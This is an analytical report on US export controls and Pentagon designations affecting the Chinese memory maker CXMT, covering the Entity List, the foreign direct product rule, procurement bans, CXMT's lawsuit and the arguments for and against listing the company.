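BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List in December 2024, but not CXMT. Exporters need a licence to supply most listed companies with anything that US export rules cover, including ordinary computers, pumps and software that would not otherwise need one. The requirement applies at all of a listed company's sites. Each entry sets its own licensing policy, usually a presumption of denial.

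American toolmakers already need a licence to supply CXMT's advanced fabs, so a listing would change little there. It would matter more for G1 lines in separate buildings, packaging sites, and research offices away from the fabs.

BIS would also have to choose which companies to name. Even a rule that automatically covered majority-owned subsidiaries would miss Changxin Xinqiao and Changxin Jidian, in which CXMT holds minority stakes.

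The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made in other countries. A Korean-made tool, for example, can fall under US rules in three ways:

- It is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- It comes from a plant that depends on such technology.
- It contains a chip from such a plant.

Nearly every chip factory uses some American tools. BIS therefore tells exporters to assume that any tool containing a chip meets this test, unless they can show otherwise.

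BIS created two versions of this rule for chipmaking tools in December 2024. One covers the most advanced tools whenever they go to China. The other covers a much wider range of tools, but at first it applied only to 16 companies that BIS had marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. In January 2025 BIS extended the wider version to every Chinese facility that produces advanced logic chips or advanced DRAM, whether or not its owner is on the list. The wider version has applied to CXMT's G3 and G4 fabs since then.

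If BIS listed CXMT with Footnote 5, the wider rule would apply to the company's other sites. A listing without Footnote 5 would add few restrictions on foreign-made tools. Even with Footnote 5, BIS normally reviews licence applications case by case if a foreign product it doesn't control does the same job. Refusing a licence in such cases would mainly pass the order to a foreign competitor.

Companies in a group of allied countries are largely exempt from both versions. The group includes Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. BIS reasons that governments in the group can control the tools themselves. Japan put advanced chipmaking tools on its own control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. A toolmaker shipping an advanced etching machine from Japan to CXMT would therefore generally need permission from the Japanese government, not the US government.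 Adding CXMT to the Entity List would leave most of that exemption in place.

### What the controls have done to CXMT

American toolmakers began withdrawing staff from CXMT's fabs in mid-February 2025, according to TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025). The withdrawal is the clearest direct effect of the January rule. TrendForce wrote that the rule covered all of CXMT's nodes, though the G1 node appears to be outside it. It expected CXMT's process development, wafer volumes and yields to suffer in 2025 and 2026, and said it would lower its forecast for the company's bit output.

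CXMT nevertheless kept adding wafers and reported better yields, so the controls clearly did not stop it from expanding.

The rules may still have slowed CXMT down. TrendForce had lowered its forecast of CXMT's output, but output could grow and still fall short of the earlier forecast. Nobody can observe how many wafers CXMT would have processed, or at what yield, if the American engineers had stayed. Revenue is an even poorer guide to the rules' effect, because most of the increase in 2026 came from higher prices.

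BIS also designed the controls to hold back advanced chips "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains", so CXMT's technology is a fairer test of them than its production volume. CXMT still trails its rivals in both cost per bit and HBM yield. But it entered the DRAM business only in 2016 and would probably be behind without any controls, so the controls cannot account for the whole gap.

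CXMT's HBM schedule is weaker evidence that the controls are working. ChinaTalk's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* reported that CXMT aimed for HBM3 in 2026 and HBM3E in 2027, and listed US controls on lithography and other equipment among the major obstacles. CXMT fell behind on HBM3, but its first small batches of HBM3E came roughly on schedule, although their yield and performance were poor.

US officials had also hoped to stop foreign companies from servicing the tools already in Chinese fabs. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* described this as a bet that yields would fall to "critically low levels" without servicing. CXMT's improving yields are evidence against that prediction, but it has not been fully tested because the exemption for allied countries left much of the decision about servicing to Japan and the Netherlands.

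CXMT may have kept expanding by using tools it bought before 2025, tools from allied countries or Chinese tools. Each would point to a different weakness in the controls, but no public data shows how much each contributed.

### The Pentagon's list and CXMT's lawsuit

Under Section 1260H, the Pentagon publishes a list of companies that it considers Chinese military companies. This list is separate from the Entity List, and exporters do not need a licence to deal with a company merely because it appears on the 1260H list. Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish the names (DLA Piper, 2026). A listing affects a company in practice through procurement laws that refer to the list and through damage to the company's reputation.

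The Pentagon first listed CXMT as a Chinese military company in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. On 13 February 2026, an updated list that omitted CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC appeared on the Federal Register website. It disappeared about half an hour later, according to Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026). The list reappeared the next day, and the Pentagon withdrew it again.

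The Pentagon's new list, published on 8 June, had 188 companies, more than 60 of them new, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). DLA Piper found it almost identical to the February version, except that it included CXMT and YMTC. The February version had been withdrawn and CXMT's original designation still stood, though many accounts call this a relisting. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomed the decision, arguing that the list helps government contractors avoid security threats and makes private companies aware of the risks of working with firms tied to China's military.

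CXMT sued the Pentagon in the federal district court in Washington on 28 August over its designation as a "Chinese military company". It said it has no affiliation with the Chinese military and makes its chips for civilian and commercial use, according to *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). It called the designation arbitrary and said it had suffered commercial harm since January 2025. CXMT also argued that its chips follow a standard civilian specification, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*.

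The Pentagon declined to comment on the litigation. Section 1260H can apply to a maker of civilian chips even if it sells nothing to the military, because the law also covers companies that contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Affiliation with China's industry ministry can be enough to qualify.

The court may therefore have to decide how close that affiliation must be. Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said the case would test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-asset regulator are enough. In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), he said that recent rulings involving Hesai, DJI and WuXi AppTec showed judges were willing to examine the government's evidence and grant temporary relief. No ruling in CXMT's case had been reported by early December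 2026.

### Who may buy CXMT's memory

Two procurement laws restrict what the US government can buy. Section 805 of the defence authorisation act for 2024 has prohibited the Pentagon from contracting with companies on the 1260H list since 30 June 2026. From June 2027, it will also prohibit the Pentagon from buying those companies' products through other suppliers, except for components, which can include memory chips inside a larger product.

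Section 5949 of the 2023 act is wider and names CXMT. From 23 December 2027, it prohibits federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from CXMT, YMTC or the Chinese foundry SMIC. Removing CXMT from the 1260H list would not lift this ban.

Neither law stops an ordinary American company from using CXMT's memory. Apple wants to buy it and needs no US licence, because export controls apply to what American companies send to CXMT and the procurement laws apply to what the government buys. From December 2027, however, Apple might have to keep CXMT chips out of the devices it sells to federal agencies. *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Senator Tom Cotton called for a ban on CXMT in the US market in November 2026.

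If CXMT were added to the Entity List, Apple could still buy and import its chips, but would need a licence to send CXMT any technology or software covered by US export rules. Returning faulty chips could also require a licence, because that would be an export to a listed company. These obstacles and the political risk might deter Apple from buying from CXMT.

| Transaction | Rules now | What an Entity List entry for CXMT would change |
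|---|---|---|
| A foreign maker sells HBM to a Chinese AI firm | Licence required, with a presumption of denial | Nothing, because CXMT is not part of the sale |
| A toolmaker supplies CXMT's advanced line | Licence required for American tools and many foreign ones; tools from Japan or the Netherlands depend mainly on those governments | Little |
| A supplier sends a spare part for an older CXMT line | Ordinary American parts usually need no licence if the building has no advanced production and no connection to a building that does | Licence required for American parts; with Footnote 5, for many foreign parts too, apart from allied exemptions |
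| Apple buys CXMT memory | Allowed | Purchase still allowed, but a licence required to send CXMT covered goods, software or technology |
| A defence contractor buys CXMT memory | Allowed for commercial products; procurement laws limit sales to the government, with the widest ban starting in December 2027 | No change to the procurement bans; the same licence requirement as for Apple |

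## Why CXMT has not been put on the Entity List, and whether it should be

CXMT was still not on the Entity List in early December 2026, as far as public reports show. An interagency committee reportedly approved its listing in 2025, but the Commerce Department never published the decision. People familiar with the matter said officials did not want to raise tensions with China during a trade truce.

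### Approved in 2025, never published

Press reports in March 2024 said that BIS was considering adding CXMT to the Entity List. BIS added 140 organisations that December, but not CXMT. In January 2025 it extended the factory controls to CXMT's main nodes but still did not list the company. BIS explains why it adds a company but not why it leaves one out, so outsiders can only guess at its reasons.

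In May 2025, Republican senators James Risch and Mike Crapo and Democratic senators Charles Schumer and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, calling CXMT's absence from the Entity List "increasingly untenable" (U.S. Senate, 2025). They cited estimates that CXMT was only three years behind the leaders in HBM. They asked him to list the company and apply the foreign direct product rule to it, so that it could not keep relying on foreign technology. Press reports that month described a draft list that included CXMT.

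The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to add to the Entity List. Its members come from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority vote, and removing one takes a unanimous vote. A listing takes effect only when BIS, which is part of Commerce, publishes it in the Federal Register, so Commerce can hold up a listing that the committee has approved.

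Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, published in June 2026, reported that more than 100 companies, including CXMT, were waiting to be added to the Entity List. Two people told the agency that the committee had approved CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and others in 2025. One source said that at least 75 Chinese organisations in chipmaking, chipmaking tools and AI had been through the committee. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had reportedly tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions.

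The sources are anonymous and BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay, but the public record fits their account. BIS had posted no additions since October 2025, which Philip Luck of the think tank CSIS called the longest gap in more than a decade. Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that the gap had still not ended on 12 November 2026.

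### The trade truce and the rule on subsidiaries

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Within days China announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals that chip, car and defence manufacturers need. The two governments then negotiated a truce. That November, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) reported, and China suspended measures of its own.

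The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the rule's one-year suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China also extended its side of the truce by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that this extension kept China's export controls on 16 American organisations suspended.

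Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, where the United States secured only a short extension, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

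The Affiliates Rule has no direct effect on CXMT while the company is not on the Entity List. Suspending the rule does not prevent BIS from adding companies to the list, so leaving CXMT off was a separate choice.

### Pressure from Congress and the Megaspeed listing

In July 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and the Democrat George Whitesides wrote to Lutnick to ask that BIS speed up a formal review for listing CXMT (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). Reuters had reported a month earlier that the committee had already approved it.

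Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick on 12 November that CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority". He wanted the government to ban CXMT's products in the United States and to deny the company American technology.

Eleven days later BIS added seven companies to the Entity List, none of them a Chinese chipmaker. They were the Singapore company Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and six related firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that one of the six belongs to Alibaba. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but did not say that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

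The Megaspeed case suggests that political pressure can overcome Commerce's reluctance. Senator Maria Cantwell had complained a week earlier that the department had failed to restrict Megaspeed despite months of warnings from the Treasury, State and Defense departments, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). News reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive had also drawn attention to the company. No comparable scandal involves CXMT, and listing a chipmaker partly owned by the Chinese state would challenge Beijing more directly.

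Commerce may also have less control over export policy than before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the bureau's November rule on remote access to AI chips. If those bodies also take over decisions about the Entity List, Kessler's reluctance will matter less.

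Congress could act without waiting for BIS. The MATCH (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) Act is intended to bring allied controls on chipmaking tools into line with American ones, through diplomacy or, if that fails, by applying US rules to foreign products. It was still a bill in June 2026, when Sobolik, in *The Trump Administration Strikes a Big Blow to China's Chip Chain*, urged Congress to act on it.

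### The case for listing

The senators argued mainly that China needs HBM for AI and that CXMT is its best chance of making it. The evidence that HBM supply limits Chinese accelerator production is good, and the limit should tighten as Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. The senators expected CXMT to produce HBM3 by early 2026, but that schedule slipped.

CXMT also produces little HBM, which weakens the claim that a listing is urgent. Supporters of a listing can reply that controls work best before a company has solved its yield problems, but this assumes a listing would deny CXMT something it needs to solve them.

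Chipmaking tools are the most likely candidate. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls at the White House and State Department, testified to a House subcommittee in November 2025. His *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025) puts tools at 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and three American companies together hold 80% to 85% of the world market for these tools. Chinese toolmakers supplied only 14% of their home market in 2023.

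McGuire described several gaps in the allied controls:

- Allied governments restrict some advanced tools but let advanced Chinese fabs buy less advanced ones, while the United States blocks both.
- They mostly allow their companies to service tools in those fabs.
- They let their companies sell most components to Chinese toolmakers.

McGuire said these gaps had helped advanced Chinese fabs expand and improve their yields. His examples were fabs that make logic chips, mainly SMIC's, but CXMT can benefit from the same gaps. Listing CXMT would close few of them, because companies in Japan and the Netherlands are largely exempt from the relevant US rules. McGuire argued that listing companies one by one cannot keep pace with China's new fabs and complex corporate structures. He wanted countrywide controls on chipmaking tools, and he wanted the exemptions for allies suspended until those allies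 adopt matching controls. His testimony therefore supports listing CXMT mainly as part of a larger package.

Supporters also point to military ties. Moolenaar and Whitesides wrote that China's leading memory makers are all "closely intertwined with the Chinese military" and that every American purchase subsidises it. Sobolik cited CXMT's part in military-civil fusion and its support from the national chip fund. CXMT denies any military affiliation, and its lawsuit over the Pentagon's list may force the government to show more of the evidence against it.

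BIS could add CXMT to the Entity List whatever the court decides. A company can be listed if it is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so, even if it sells nothing to a military. BIS could cite CXMT's role in supplying memory for Chinese AI chips, for which the public evidence is stronger than for direct military work.

Some arguments in the letters and in Sobolik's article concern American purchases of CXMT memory. Sobolik warned that China could tamper with the firmware (built-in software) in memory products or cut off supply in a crisis, as it did when it stopped rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Moolenaar and Whitesides feared that subsidised Chinese memory would drive other makers out of business. The risk of dependence has precedents, but the firmware attack is a prediction. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would be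 a poor remedy for either risk, because it would restrict exports to CXMT but leave Apple free to buy its chips.

### The case against, and the replies

The administration seems to have worried most about Chinese retaliation. According to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian criticised the Entity List after the June report, and experts called the delay a positive signal for relations. These statements were partly diplomatic messaging, but China has shown that it can retaliate. Its rare earth controls of October 2025 came days after the Affiliates Rule, and the United States then suspended the rule.

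China put ten American organisations on its own export control list on 22 June 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*). This was two weeks after the Pentagon had put CXMT on its new list, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

Supporters of a listing reply that the United States cannot let the threat of retaliation decide its security policy. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the long gap in listings showed trade policy "overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Retaliation is a real risk, but its scale is hard to predict. The Affiliates Rule affected thousands of companies at once, so China may respond less strongly to a listing of CXMT alone. The Megaspeed listing, which included an Alibaba subsidiary, is a closer comparison, though it affected much less of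 China's chip industry than a CXMT listing would.

American toolmakers could lose sales if CXMT were listed. McGuire, who favours stricter controls, acknowledged that allied companies had replaced American suppliers at several advanced Chinese fabs and gained market share. At CXMT's advanced fabs, most of that loss has already happened, so a listing would mainly threaten sales to its other sites.

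Controls can also speed up China's replacement of foreign tools. By McGuire's figures, Chinese toolmakers more than doubled their market share between 2020 and 2023. YMTC has been on the Entity List since December 2022, and Sobolik wrote that it is sourcing more than half of the equipment for its third Wuhan fab domestically. CXMT might do the same if it were listed.

The usual reply is that China wanted its own tools long before the controls and would be buying more of them anyway, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much the controls added. McGuire also argued that advanced tools are unusually hard to copy, citing a forecast by ASML's chief executive that China would need 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. But that forecast comes from an interested party, and it concerns lithography machines that CXMT has never been able to buy and does not use to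 make its DRAM.

How much a listing would strain relations with allies depends on its terms. An ordinary listing would keep the exemption for Japan and the Netherlands and require little of either government. Suspending the exemption, as McGuire proposed, would hurt companies such as Tokyo Electron and ASML and could provoke a serious dispute. The United States originally chose narrower controls partly to win those governments' cooperation. McGuire replies that US rules on foreign-made goods have worked before and that allies' customers in China benefit from every gap in the controls.

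The last objection is that memory is scarce. DRAM prices have surged because of demand for computing power, as Akhter (2026), in *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, wrote in August, and slowing CXMT's expansion would make the shortage worse. A rough calculation shows by how much. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT's capacity would grow from 265,000 to 350,000 wafers a month during 2026, an increase of 32%. CXMT shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025, so if each wafer kept producing the same amount of memory, its expansion would add about:

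0.32 × 9% ≈ 3% of world supply

A listing could have removed at most that much in a year, if it had stopped the expansion completely but left existing production alone. The actual loss would probably be much smaller. But in a severe shortage, even 1% less memory can raise prices noticeably. Moolenaar and Whitesides accepted that there is a shortage but argued that relying on Chinese memory would create a worse problem later.

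### What a listing would add if foreign suppliers did not follow

The effect of listing CXMT on toolmakers would depend on their country, because US rules already treat Korean suppliers differently from Japanese and Dutch ones. The table shows what would change for toolmakers in each country.

| Toolmaker's country | Sales to CXMT's advanced fabs now | Ordinary listing | Listing with Footnote 5 |
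|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence required | Licence also required for CXMT's other sites | Same as an ordinary listing |
| South Korea | Licence required for many tools | Little change | Licence also required for many tools for CXMT's other sites |
| Japan and the Netherlands | Mainly up to their own governments | Little change | Little change, because of the exemption |

South Korean toolmakers therefore cannot ignore US restrictions, while Japanese and Dutch toolmakers could keep selling whatever their governments allow. If a Japanese or Dutch company offers an equivalent tool, BIS may see less reason to refuse a licence to a Korean competitor.

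A listing would probably affect CXMT's HBM production most in packaging, where existing controls are looser. Footnote 5 could make it harder for CXMT to buy Korean machines for stacking and bonding dies. CXMT could respond by buying Japanese or Chinese machines, or by leaving more stacking to partners such as Tongfu Microelectronics. A listing of CXMT would not automatically cover machines that Tongfu buys for its own plants.

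If CXMT were listed, some suppliers might stop doing business with it even where the law allows it. Liang noted that BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a red flag, and that banks and suppliers often avoid such companies altogether. This extra deterrent may be weak for CXMT, since the Pentagon's list already warns companies about it and toolmakers value large Chinese orders.

Earlier listings give some evidence of how a listing would affect CXMT. McGuire said that Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) nearly went out of business after the United States listed it in 2018. Jinhua is a DRAM maker like CXMT, but it was only starting production and had few alternatives to American tools. SMIC, listed in 2020, has kept expanding its advanced production with tools and servicing from US allies, although McGuire judged that it would be further ahead with full access to American tools. YMTC, which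 is also listed, is building another fab.

CXMT now looks much more like SMIC or YMTC than like Jinhua in 2018, with three working fabs, large profits and access to Japanese, Dutch and Chinese tools. It has kept growing with much of the foreign direct product rule already in force at its advanced fabs, which casts doubt on the senators' prediction that a listing with that rule would "significantly constrain" it. An ordinary listing would probably cause delays and higher costs at its older lines and packaging sites. Footnote 5 would add some pressure on HBM packaging. A much larger effect would require Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more tools and servicing, which they could do even if the United States didn't list CXMT.
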